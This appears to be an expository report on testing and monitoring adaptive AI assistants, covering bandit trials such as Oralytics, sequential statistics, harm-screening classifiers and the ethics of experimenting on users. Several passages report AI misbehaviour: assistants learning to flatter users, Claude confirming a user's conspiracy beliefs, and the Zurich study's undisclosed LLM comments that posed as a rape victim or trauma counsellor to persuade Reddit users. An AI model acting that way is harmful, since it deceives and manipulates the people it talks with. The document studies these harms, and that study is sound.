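The best precedent is Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth properly. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in an Oral Health Clinical Trial*, by Trella, Zhang and colleagues, describes the app's first phase, a registered trial that ran from September 2023 to July 2024. The trial enrolled 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles and gave each an electric toothbrush with sensors. For 70 days, an algorithm decided before each morning and evening brushing whether to send a prompt, making 140 decisions per person. Because of a fault in saving the data, the analysis included only 72 people.

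The algorithm was a form of Thompson sampling that pooled everyone's data and updated its estimates every Sunday morning. It used the time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts and whether the person had opened the app the day before. The team replaced the usual abrupt choice between options with a smooth one, for the reason Zhang, Closser and colleagues give.

Most of the other precautions guarded against breakdowns, because an improvised repair would have changed the registered treatment. Every morning the system drew up a schedule for the next 70 days, so a phone that lost contact could follow the last schedule it had received. If the system failed to build a schedule properly, it sent prompts with a probability of 50%. It stored damaged data but did not learn from them. The trial needed all three procedures. On four days the algorithm's server failed, affecting 23 or 24 people each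 time, and their phones kept following the old schedule.

The team also checked whether pooling had been worthwhile by rerunning the trial 500 times with simulated patients modelled on the real ones. The average on the team's measure of brushing was 69.7 seconds with pooling and 69.4 seconds when the algorithm learned separately for each person. Trella and colleagues conclude that pooling was worth it, but 0.3 seconds is a tiny gain. At the 25th percentile, below which the worst quarter of brushers fall, the figures were 43.05 and 43.02 seconds, a difference well within the simulation's margin of error. Pooling did no damage there, but these results give little reason to expect it to help people who are doing badly.

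The paper leaves the main health results to a separate analysis. Everyone in the first phase had the learning algorithm, so that phase can't show whether learning worked better than a fixed schedule. The second phase has a control group, which gets the toothbrush and an app that records brushing but not the coaching. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, a copy of the registry entry, lists 230 planned participants, a start in January 2026 and completion in September 2027, so no results are due yet.

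That trial will test coaching and learning together. If the coached group brushes better, ordinary prompts at fixed times might have worked as well, and only a third group given such prompts could show whether they would. Zhang, Closser and colleagues expected the trial to focus on overall dental health, but according to Veeva's *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*, the primary outcome is how well people keep to the recommended brushing over 19 weeks.

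### Could the personalization be chance?

An algorithm can seem to have learned what suits a person when it has only responded to chance. If a few early suggestions happen to precede long walks, the algorithm sends more of them, and its estimates of their benefit may rise steadily. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) developed a test for this in *Did we personalize?* and applied it to the later HeartSteps trial, in which the algorithm learned separately for each of 91 users.

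The researchers first defined what would look like personalization. Each day the algorithm estimated whether a suggestion would help a user in her current situation. They marked a user as "interesting" if the estimate was favourable on at least 90% of days, or on at most 10%. Of the 63 users with enough data, 18 met this definition.

The researchers then built a simulated version of each user from her own data, in which suggestions had no effect on her steps. They kept her real circumstances and the unexplained ups and downs in her walking, ran the algorithm on this simulated user 500 times, and counted how often chance alone produced an interesting pattern. About a fifth of the simulated trials had a more extreme count than 18, so that count by itself is not evidence of personalization.

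The direction of the patterns is more informative. In the real trial, 17 of the 18 users had favourable estimates, more than in any of the 500 simulations, and only one had unfavourable estimates, fewer than in any simulation. When each user was compared with their own simulations, 13 of the 18 had patterns that the simulations almost never produced, and the other five users' patterns could easily be chance. The algorithm also seemed to have learned that suggestions worked differently when a user's recent activity was more variable. The data did not support the team's expectation that engagement with the app would matter in the same way.

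Trella and colleagues applied the method to Oralytics and found that one promising result was misleading. The algorithm's estimates rose for morning prompts to people who had brushed poorly, had received several prompts and had not opened the app, but simulations in which prompts had no benefit produced much the same rise. The evidence held up for evening prompts to a similar group who had received few prompts. It also held up for people who already brushed well and used the app, for whom the algorithm had learned that a morning prompt was not worth sending.

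This test could help detect targeted flattery. If a bandit appears to have learned that 20 of 400 users respond best to agreement, researchers can rerun it on simulated users who reward agreement and frankness equally. But the test shows only whether the algorithm picked up a real pattern in its reward. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues did not test whether personalization made people walk more. The test also requires a model of how users respond, which is much harder to build for free conversation than for step counts.

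### Bandits combined with language models

Two papers describe one field study that combined bandit algorithms with a language model. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the statistical results, and *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds interviews with nine participants. Of the 93 people who enrolled, mostly young adults at a university, 54 took part actively. Each day for 28 days, they described their day and their state of mind in an app and received one message encouraging exercise. The app randomly picked one of five methods to produce each message.

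The message could stress the benefits of exercise, stress the costs of inactivity, compare the person with others or prompt them to track their own progress. Participants rated 941 messages from 1 to 5:

| Who chose the type of message | Who wrote it | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Psychologists, as a fixed template | 2.62 |
| Bandit | Psychologists, as a fixed template | 2.76 |
| Language model | Language model | 3.79 |
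| Language model with the user's history | Language model | 3.89 |
| Bandit | Language model | 3.79 |

People clearly preferred the language model's messages to the templates, but they rated the model's three versions alike, with no significant difference from either a bandit or a history of earlier messages. Hofer and colleagues think people mainly wanted a reply that acknowledged what they had written. The templates could not do this, and one participant complained of having written a whole message "for like nothing". The templates were also shorter, which may partly explain the preference.

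The study is weak evidence against bandits. Each of the two bandits was shared by all participants and learned from fewer than 200 ratings, spread over four types of message. The method changed daily and everyone experienced all five, so the study compares the methods on single messages rather than over a month of use. It also can't show whether any method made people more active. Only 28 participants completed both motivation surveys, which found no clear change, and Song and colleagues suggest measuring daily steps in future.

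Letting the language model choose the type of message creates another problem for trials. It stressed the benefits of exercise in 60 to 70% of its messages, while the bandits spread their choices more evenly. Analysts can see a bandit's probabilities, but nobody had set or recorded the probability with which the language model chose each type. Researchers therefore can't properly estimate the effect of its choices, and Ozolcer and Bae's study of a health coach has the same problem. The solution is to have a bandit or a random draw choose the type and the language model write the text, which did not lower ratings in the bandit study.

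### When the user changes as well

Even if the assistant stayed the same, its effect could change because people learn to use it, come to rely on it or stop paying attention. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) recommend that trials measure this directly. Their main example is a doctor who receives advice from an algorithm on one patient after another. They reviewed 274 trials of such advice and found that only 51 dealt with changes in the user's behaviour.

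Their proposal translates readily to an assistant with memory. Suppose that in week eight, users make the following shares of sound decisions about their health (the numbers are invented):

| Experience with memory | Sound decisions in week eight |
|---|---|
| Never | 60% |
| Since week one | 58% |
| For the first time in week eight | 66% |
| Until week seven, then none | 55% |

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, each a difference between two of these groups:

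- *Global effect*, always against never: 58 − 60 = −2 points.
- *Immediate effect*, first use against never: 66 − 60 = +6 points.
- *Habituation effect*, always against first use: 58 − 66 = −8 points.
- *Skilling effect*, memory withdrawn against never: 55 − 60 = −5 points.

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Researchers who measured only the global effect would find a small loss and might conclude that memory hardly matters. The separate effects show that memory is useful at first but that people gradually come to use it badly, and the skilling effect shows that they decide worse without it than if they had never had it. A developer might therefore change how the assistant presents what it remembers instead of removing memory.

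To estimate all four, Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* design. Some people always have the algorithm's help, some never do, some gain it at different times, and some lose it at different times. Because the design spreads participants over many groups, it estimates the global effect less precisely than a simple comparison of people who always have help with people who never do. Randomizing every decision separately would give a more precise estimate, but generally a biased one if earlier help affects later decisions.

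The proposal assumes an algorithm that stays fixed throughout the trial. If the assistant adapts, the habituation effect would mix changes in the user with changes in the assistant. Researchers could separate them by splitting the people who first get memory in week eight. For half of them, the system would have built a profile since week one without using it, while the other half would start with an empty profile. If 66% of decisions were sound with the full profile and 61% with the empty one, the assistant's learning would have added 5 points. Suppose the figure was 58% among people who had used memory all along. The 8-point gap between them and the full-profile group would come mainly from their seven weeks of using memory, although the two groups' profiles would also differ somewhat because memory had already shaped the conversations behind one set of them.

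## How can harm be noticed and stopped while the assistant is in use?

Most trials report their results at the end, but a developer needs to know that an assistant is harming people while it is happening, whether that is in week three of a six-month trial or after release, when no trial is running. Testing the data every day would raise the risk of a false alarm above the usual 5%, which holds only when researchers test once, at a sample size they chose in advance.

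### Why repeated checks produce false alarms

Suppose adaptation has no effect on mood. The measured difference between users with and without it will still vary by chance as data arrive, and on any given day it has a 5% chance of looking significant. Someone who checks daily and stops at the first significant result therefore has a more than 5% chance of wrongly concluding that adaptation affects mood.

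*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) simulated a survey in which people choose at random between invented political candidates. An ordinary statistical test, run after every ten respondents from the 100th to the 2,500th, gave a false alarm at some point in about 35% of the simulations. The rate approaches 100% if the checking never ends, as *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) found for tests on Adobe's marketing software.

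### Methods that allow checking at any time

Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, proposed p-values for A/B tests that stay correct whenever someone looks at them. Many newer methods use a running score called an *e-process*, which works like a gambler's money. The gambler starts with 1 and bets that there is harm, at odds that are fair if there is none. Say 10% of a user's weeks are bad anyway, and the gambler bets on 20%. A bad week multiplies the money by 0.2/0.1 = 2, and a good week by 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89. If nothing is wrong, the average multiplier is

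0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89 ≈ 1,

so the gambler can't expect a profit. In such a game the chance that the money *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1/20. A developer can therefore check every week, raise the alarm as soon as the score reaches 20, and keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. Five bad weeks in a row would be enough, since 2⁵ = 32.

A *confidence sequence* applies the same idea to an estimate. It is a series of intervals, one for each moment *t*, such that

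P(the true effect lies inside the interval at every *t*) ≥ 95%.

An ordinary confidence interval has that guarantee at only one moment. An interval that has it at every moment must be wider. The formula that Maharaj and colleagues use multiplies the standard error by at least 3 instead of 2. In the invented trial of a memory profile, the result of 6 ± 1.4 percentage points would become roughly 6 ± 2.1.

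Maharaj and colleagues needed two to three times as many participants to detect an effect with confidence sequences as reliably as with a single test at the planned end. In 2,089 real A/B tests, they found 901 significant differences with the ordinary test and 596 with confidence sequences. Nobody knows how many of the other 300 or so were false alarms and how many were real effects that the stricter method missed.

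Large effects can be detected with less data. Molitor and colleagues reanalysed a survey of 18,021 Europeans about which asylum seekers they would admit. The effect of the applicant's reason for migrating was clear after about 400 respondents, while the effect of coming from Syria took about 5,800. A severe and common harm would also show up early. However, these versions rely on approximations that need many participants, so they are little help to one woman with eight pairs of weeks of data.

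If a trial has a fixed end, researchers can instead use a *group sequential design*, in which they plan a limited number of looks at the data and set a stricter threshold for each. Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026), in *Let Them Peek*, argue that always-valid methods lose sensitivity by allowing for later looks that will never happen. Their design at Meta allowed daily looks from the fifth day. On about 2,000 real tests, it cut the average length from 14 days to 8, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. They did not compare it with always-valid methods, but in Maharaj and colleagues' simulations a group sequential design was more sensitive. It is probably the better choice for a three-month trial with a weekly review, while a confidence sequence suits an assistant that stays in use indefinitely. With either method, a trial that stops at the first alarm tends to overestimate the harm, because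 chance has often pushed the estimate up when it crosses the threshold.

All these guarantees depend on assumptions that can fail in practice. Low moods cluster in time, and this serial correlation makes the gambler's odds unfair. Perini and colleagues had to correct for it at Meta, where the same people supply data day after day. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that, on real streams of forecasts, one family of detectors raised an alarm in all 135 runs, whatever the threshold. The system's automatic response to the alarms caused the damage.

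A developer can test an alarm by running it on two groups that both have the same frozen assistant, where every alarm is false.

### Screening a million users

An alarm about the average doesn't identify anyone. Suppose a developer tests each of a million users for harm, that adaptation has harmed 1,000 of them, and that the test has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
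|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Not harmed | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| All users | 50,750 | 949,250 | 1,000,000 |

Only 800 of the 50,750 flagged users, or 1.6%, have come to harm. Harm is so rare that even a decent test, which flags 80% of harmed users and 5% of unharmed ones, flags far more unharmed users than harmed ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes the same point about its own detection of users in crisis, which it compares to testing for a rare disease. False flags also accumulate with repeated testing. If the developer ran an independent test every week, 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93% of unharmed users would be flagged at least once within a year.

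The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of flags that are false. A standard way to control it, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, ranks all *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank *k* for which

p-value at rank *k* ≤ (*k* / *m*) × *q*.

It then flags the users at ranks 1 to *k*. If the tests are independent, on average no more than a share *q* of the flags are false. With *q* = 10%, a one-sided test and bell-shaped errors, the method would flag about 18 people in this example, 16 of whom have been harmed. But it would miss the other 984 of the 1,000 harmed users. Shrinking individual estimates towards the average would also remove many false flags, with a similar loss of correct ones.

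A better use of the 50,750 flags is to treat each one as a reason to measure again. Suppose the second measurement detects 90% of the harmed and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

harmed: 800 × 0.9 = 720

not harmed: 49,950 × 0.01 ≈ 500

Of the 1,220 people who remain, 59% have been harmed, and a developer could afford to have someone talk to all 1,220. The scheme still misses 280 people who have been harmed. It also works only if the two measurements make different mistakes. If the test flags a novelist because her drafts are full of despair, a second program that reads the same drafts will probably flag her too. A short questionnaire would not make that mistake, but some people won't answer it.

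### What a classifier of text can measure

Only automated measurements are easy for a developer to make on a million people. Usually a language model reads conversations and answers set questions about them. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes an early large-scale attempt by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers made about 36 million automated classifications of over 3 million ChatGPT conversations, and no person read the conversations. Five of the 25 classifiers looked for broad themes such as loneliness or dependence. The other 20 looked for details, such as the assistant calling the user by a pet name, and ran only if a related theme had been found.

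Phang and colleagues followed people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode on at least one day. Most of the roughly 6,000 they analysed rarely or never set off a given classifier, while a few did so in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most people's rates stayed level or fell, but a small group's rose. A developer would want to find this group, though the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in people's lives had caused the rise. Among about 400 users who had also answered a survey, those who considered ChatGPT a friend set off the classifiers more often, which suggests that the classifiers detect real differences between groups of people.

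*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from Anthropic and two academic groups, covers 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. About 1 conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs, for instance because Claude confirmed that the user was the victim of a conspiracy. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that the user's beliefs had actually been distorted. The researchers consider such figures a lower bound, because someone who regrets following a reply may never return to say so.

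The figures could also be too high. The larger model came within one level of a human rating more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale this means that "moderate" and "severe" count as agreement. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, these errors would account for 0.05 of the 0.076 percentage points. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) had a similar problem. Its classifier found 78% of the conversations in which people were mainly expressing themselves, but only 35% of the conversations it labelled that way were correct, so the paper treats its estimate as an upper bound. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could only analyse single conversations, so their method can't detect a gradual change in one user.

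Even a perfect reading of the text might reveal little about the person. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 766 people who donated their chats and filled in a standard depression questionnaire. Given one person with at least moderate symptoms and one without, the best statistical model identified which was which 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It flagged 49% of the people with such symptoms. Of everyone it flagged, 34% had them, compared with 25% of all participants, so the flag added little. The model only counted types of words, and a language model that read whole histories might do better. But asking people directly took only eight questions, while the histories ran to about 240 conversations per person.

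An automatic score may change when the same conversation is scored again. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) had three models repeatedly rate the same call-centre conversations. Only 31 of 213 measures of the speakers' states met the study's criteria for reliability. Some others were stable as averages but not for individuals. The models were from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may be more consistent.

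Classifiers are therefore safer for comparing groups than for judging a person, but errors weaken that comparison too. Suppose adaptation doubles the share of harmed users from 0.1% to 0.2%, and a classifier has the same 80% power and 5% false-alarm rate as before. The share of users flagged would rise from 5.08% to 5.15%. With half a million users in each group, the margin of error is 0.09 percentage points, which is larger than the increase, so the developer could not reliably detect the doubling even with a million users. An error-free measure would show a clear difference of 0.1 ± 0.015 points. Adaptation can also affect the classifier by changing the assistant's wording. If the classifier counts pet names, a warmer assistant will set it off more often even if users are no worse off.

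### What should follow a signal?

About 62 of every 63 people with a flag in the screening example are unharmed, so the response to a flag should be something that does a healthy person no damage. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the usual options after an alarm, which include an audit, human review, a fallback and the suspension of a feature. The developer should decide beforehand which signal leads to which response. An invented plan for a trial of an adapting assistant could look like this:

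| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| One user's running score reaches 20 | Ask the user a few questions about mood and sleep |
| The answers confirm a marked decline | Offer the non-adapting version and contact with a person |
| The confidence sequence for severe low mood shows harm | Pause adaptation for everyone in the trial |
| A suicide attempt or psychotic episode | Pause adaptation for that user; independent review within a day |

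The third row is a *stopping rule*. It can reasonably require less evidence than a rule for declaring adaptation beneficial, because a false alarm means users lose some convenience for a few weeks, while missing real harm may be far worse.

The Oralytics toothbrushing trial has the most detailed published plan for monitoring a learning algorithm. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) sorts faults into three levels. Red faults endanger participants or the trial's data, for example when the algorithm sends far too many prompts. Yellow faults stop the algorithm from learning or personalizing. Green faults do no lasting damage if someone records them for the analysis. Red and yellow faults triggered an immediate email to the engineers, and staff checked daily that the number of prompts each participant received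 was within preset limits.

By spring 2024 the algorithm had caused no red faults. The system caught a yellow fault when, as more people joined, the software exceeded its limit on data requests and received empty replies. Clinical staff, rather than an automatic check, noticed that only a few participants had any prompts scheduled. Another part of the software had stopped waiting for the algorithm's answer and sent out blank schedules. For an assistant, a red fault might be a profile that contains another user's memories. But these checks test only whether the system works as designed. An assistant could pass them all even if its design led it to learn to flatter someone into a bad decision.

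A *data monitoring committee* judges harm to people. In clinical trials, it usually consists of a few doctors and statisticians with no stake in the result. The committee sees each group's results during the trial, but the people running the trial don't. This keeps the researchers from treating participants differently once one group seems to be doing better, and it means that the people who recommend stopping won't lose anything if the trial ends. The separation would matter even more at an AI company, because the company may see daily use rise while users' wellbeing falls.

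A committee can help only if the developer acts on its advice. Perini and colleagues report that people in charge of experiments often wait for more data after a signal to stop. If they ignore a signal to abandon a feature, the feature gets extra chances to reach the launch threshold by luck. Perini and colleagues propose that software carry out the decision automatically. For harm, an automatic pause followed by the committee's review seems best, since a developer can easily end a pause that proves unnecessary.

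### Going back without making things worse

The developer can return to a non-adapting version only if they have kept one and tested it. Oralytics could fall back on random prompts, but an assistant without its memory may seem unfamiliar to the user. Removing a single memory is less disruptive. If a profile records that a user's neighbours are spying on him, the developer could delete that entry and keep the ones about his diet and his daughter's name. But this may achieve little if the assistant can still search the old chats or has stored other inferences based on the same belief. To find those chats and inferences, the developer would have to record which conversation each entry came from.

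Morrin warns against abrupt endings. Psychotherapy that ends too early tends to have worse outcomes, and a dropped call to a crisis line can interrupt someone who is calming down. Both findings concern human support rather than chatbots, but they are reasons to tell users what is changing and to keep the conversation going while they find help. OpenAI says it passes sensitive conversations to safer models and has expanded access to crisis lines. Sehgal and colleagues expect users to ignore a standard warning attached to every health question. They suggest pointing someone to help when that person discloses more than is usual for them.

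Human contact is the response in shortest supply. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Platformer calculated that, with 800 million users, this is 1.2 million people a week. If one counsellor could speak to 50 of them a week, the company would need 24,000 counsellors. This is a strong practical reason for a second measurement before a person steps in, except where the message itself shows immediate danger.

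### Incident reports

A trial of ordinary size is unlikely to detect very rare harm. Suppose adaptation causes a psychotic episode in 1 user in 100,000 within three months. A three-month trial of adaptation in 400 people would have a 0.4% chance of including a case, but 100 million users would have about 1,000 cases. If nobody in the trial has an episode, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 130.

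Such cases become known because a doctor, a relative or the user reports them. Morrin describes a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, including over 3,000 messages about his mental health. Morrin proposes that clinicians file a brief report whenever they suspect that a chatbot contributed to an episode, that patients be able to donate their transcripts, and that researchers link both to health records. For an adapting assistant, the report should also include the model version and a copy of the memory profile from the time of the episode.

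Reports alone can't establish how often adaptation causes harm. Many cases never reach anyone who would report them, a news story can prompt many reports, and many of the hundreds of millions of users will have breakdowns unrelated to the assistant. But a company could make reports far more informative by introducing a new form of adaptation to randomly chosen users first. Suppose 10 million people have it and 10 million don't yet, and clinicians report 300 episodes in the first group and 200 in the second. The difference of 100 has a margin of error of about 44, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The comparison is fair only if clinicians are equally likely to report episodes in both groups, so they should report each episode before learning which version the patient had.

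## When is it acceptable to experiment continually on users?

If a company first introduces a new form of adaptation to randomly chosen users, it can detect very rare harm, but it is experimenting on millions of people without asking them. Online companies do this routinely. According to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*, social media platforms don't ask users to consent to A/B tests and rarely tell them about the tests.

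Medical research ethics allows researchers to experiment on a person only if she has understood and agreed to that particular study, people with no stake in it have reviewed the plan, and she can leave at any time without penalty. These rules took shape after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Preventing harm is only part of their purpose. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) quotes the bioethicist Angeliki Kerasidou as saying that consent "underpins respect for persons and supports individual autonomy". On this view, a secret experiment can wrong someone even if it does her no harm.

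Defenders of such experiments point out that a company that releases a new memory system to everyone at once exposes all its users to the same risks, also without asking them, and has no comparison group to learn from. In slides for a talk, Meyer (2019), a bioethicist at the American health system Geisinger, argues that hospitals, businesses, schools and governments are often ethically obliged to experiment, because they control who gets what and should find out what effects their policies have.

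This argument works only if the company could defend giving either option to everyone, measures how users fare and acts on the result. It doesn't justify testing an option that nobody would openly release, such as deliberate flattery. The comparison with a rollout is also incomplete, because users can read about an announced feature, switch it off or leave, while users who don't know about a test can do none of these things.

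### Do people object to experiments or to what they contain?

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people. Each participant read about someone who gave everybody policy A, gave everybody policy B, or randomly assigned people to A or B to find out which worked better. In one story, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the average rating was 3.93 for printing the checklist on doctors' badges and 4.35 for putting it on posters, but only 2.74 for randomly assigning doctors to one or the other to compare them.

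None of the stories mentioned consent. Yet in the four experiments whose comments the researchers classified, 18% of people who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or informed those affected, compared with fewer than 1% of people who read about a policy.

In seven further scenarios, these percentages of participants found the decision inappropriate (the fourth column is a simple sum):

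| Scenario | Policy A | Policy B | A + B | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5 | 8.8 | 24.3 | 21.2 |
| Self-driving cars | 11.5 | 19.0 | 30.5 | 28.0 |
| Retirement plans | 19.4 | 19.4 | 38.8 | 36.8 |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4 | 9.9 | 19.3 | 16.7 |
| Relieving poverty | 24.0 | 10.7 | 34.7 | 35.0 |
| Teachers' wellbeing | 12.1 | 27.8 | 39.9 | 31.7 |
| Basic income | 20.6 | 18.9 | 39.5 | 21.9 |

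The sum matters because of an objection from Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*. Suppose a restaurant randomly serves guests a dessert with milk or one with peanuts. If 30% can't have milk and another 30% can't have peanuts, 60% will object to the experiment, even though none of them dislikes experiments. In the table, objections to the experiment exceed the sum only once, by 0.3 points.

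But the sum is an upper limit, because it counts twice anyone who dislikes both policies. Dietvorst and colleagues estimated the overlap by asking 99 new people to rate both policies. After this adjustment, the average rating was 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for each person's less-liked policy. They concluded that people object to bad policies, or to what a description of an experiment reveals, rather than to experimenting itself.

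In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) had 1,955 people rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, people rated the experiment lower, on average, than whichever policy they each liked less. Across all five, 24% of participants called the experiment inappropriate while objecting to neither policy. So some people do dislike experiments themselves, but opinion was divided, since 44% ranked the experiment as the worst option and 37% ranked it as the best.

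Vogt, Heck and colleagues, in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, found similar attitudes among 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 laypeople. The aversion was weakest for new COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, where nobody could assume that experts already knew the answer. Researchers still dispute how far the finding generalizes. Mazar and colleagues reproduced it in a direct replication but not in six altered versions. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that these versions changed too many things at once to explain why the results differed.

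All of this evidence comes from reactions to short stories. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *New Article Surveys Landscape of Empirical Ethics Research* (2025) notes that most such research has this limitation. Even a solid finding wouldn't settle the ethics, because someone who objects to a secret test but not to an equally secret rollout could resolve the inconsistency by objecting to both.

### A duty to contribute to learning

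Hospitals have faced this problem for longer than technology companies. In *An ethics framework for a learning health care system*, Faden, Kass and colleagues (2013) reject a sharp distinction between research and practice in which research needs heavy oversight and practice needs little. They warn that this distinction gives hospitals an incentive to make a project less rigorous so that it won't count as research. Technology companies have a similar incentive to call an experiment product improvement.

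Their framework has seven obligations. Hospitals should respect patients' rights and dignity, respect doctors' judgement, give each patient the best care, avoid imposing other burdens such as lost privacy, reduce unjust inequalities and keep learning. The seventh and most controversial obligation is that patients should contribute to the learning, because they benefit from what earlier patients contributed. For instance, patients should normally let researchers study their anonymized records, but a trial of an experimental device still requires each patient's express consent.

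For activities in between, Faden and colleagues ask how an activity changes a patient's expected benefit, whether it limits her choices and how much those choices matter to her. Few patients, for example, care how often a hospital repeats a simple laboratory test. By this standard, a company could vary the layout of an assistant's answers about spreadsheets without asking users. It would need a user's consent for a memory profile that might change what she believes or whom she confides in, because that affects how she runs her life.

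The duty to contribute is also harder to defend for users than for patients. Doctors owe each patient good care, and under the framework, hospitals should change their practice when they learn something. A company that keeps its results secret, or uses them mainly to increase subscriptions, can't claim that users owe it their participation. It would have a better case if it published its findings and removed harmful features.

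### Facebook's emotional contagion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users. For some of them, each friend's post containing a positive word had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out whenever the feed loaded. Others lost negative posts in the same way, and comparison groups lost posts at random. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported in 2014 that people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words.

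Facebook did not tell the users about the experiment before or afterwards. The paper treated their acceptance of the company's data policy as informed consent, but that policy didn't mention research until four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the study because Facebook had run it and he had seen only the results. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern about consent and the chance to opt out, and Facebook set up an internal review process.

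Meyer and colleagues cite the Facebook study among experiments that drew objections even though the company could have changed the feed for everyone. Dietvorst and colleagues reply that the famous controversies involved practices people would have disliked anyway. Dietvorst and colleagues' explanation seems better here, because Facebook would hardly have announced a policy of hiding cheerful posts. The average effect was tiny, but the researchers measured only the words in users' posts, so they couldn't tell whether the week-long experiment had made a few depressed users much worse.

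### The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment

In r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over about four months, University of Zurich researchers posted comments there without disclosing that a language model had written them. The Decoder counts 1,783 comments. Some accounts were presented as belonging to a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. One version tailored its arguments to the person it was answering and had the highest success rate, 18%.

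According to Ho, the university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers contacted its moderators only after the experiment. As The Decoder reports in *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, they also falsely told the model in its instructions that the users had given informed consent, and said that it need not worry about ethics or privacy.

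The researchers argued that people who know about a study behave differently, so a study with consent can't show how secret persuasion works. They said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it wasn't harmful. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university at first defended publication. The university considered the risks minimal and the insights important, but gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit then announced legal demands, the researchers decided not to publish, and the ethics committee promised stricter reviews that would involve online communities.

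Checking each comment could not prevent the damage to trust. One moderator told Ho that he had joined the forum to talk to human beings and felt violated. The researchers also had alternatives. The moderators often help with studies when researchers ask first, and they pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. The moderators would have refused this experiment, but the researchers should still have asked.

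### Consent that lasts for months, and disclosure

Facebook's experiment lasted a week, but an adaptive assistant can change a lot during a six-month trial. A user who joins in January agrees to talk to an assistant that has little information about her. By June, its profile may include her diagnosis and the details of her divorce, and the provider may have replaced the model. Asking for full consent every week would only teach her to click "agree". It would be better to send a short monthly reminder with a button for leaving, and to ask for consent again when something important changes, such as the kind of data stored, the model or the evidence of harm.

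Researchers can tell users about a trial without ruining its blinding. Patients in SAMSON, the statin trial, could know that some bottles contained placebo without knowing which ones. Similarly, a user can know that her assistant's memory will vary without knowing which version she has today. If even knowing the subject of the study would influence her, she can agree in advance to let the researchers withhold it until the end.

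Knowing this may still change her behaviour, since someone who knows that researchers are studying flattery may be less easily flattered. But this applies equally to both conditions, so the comparison stays fair, although the effect may be smaller than among unsuspecting users. The Zurich team's argument for secrecy is therefore much weaker for assistants, whose users already know that they are talking to an AI.

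### Uncertainty that ends for one user first

*Equipoise*, genuine uncertainty about which condition is better, is the usual justification for assigning people to conditions at random. In 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman proposed that the relevant uncertainty is the expert community's, not the individual doctor's. By that standard, a trial can continue until the evidence would convince most experts that one condition is better.

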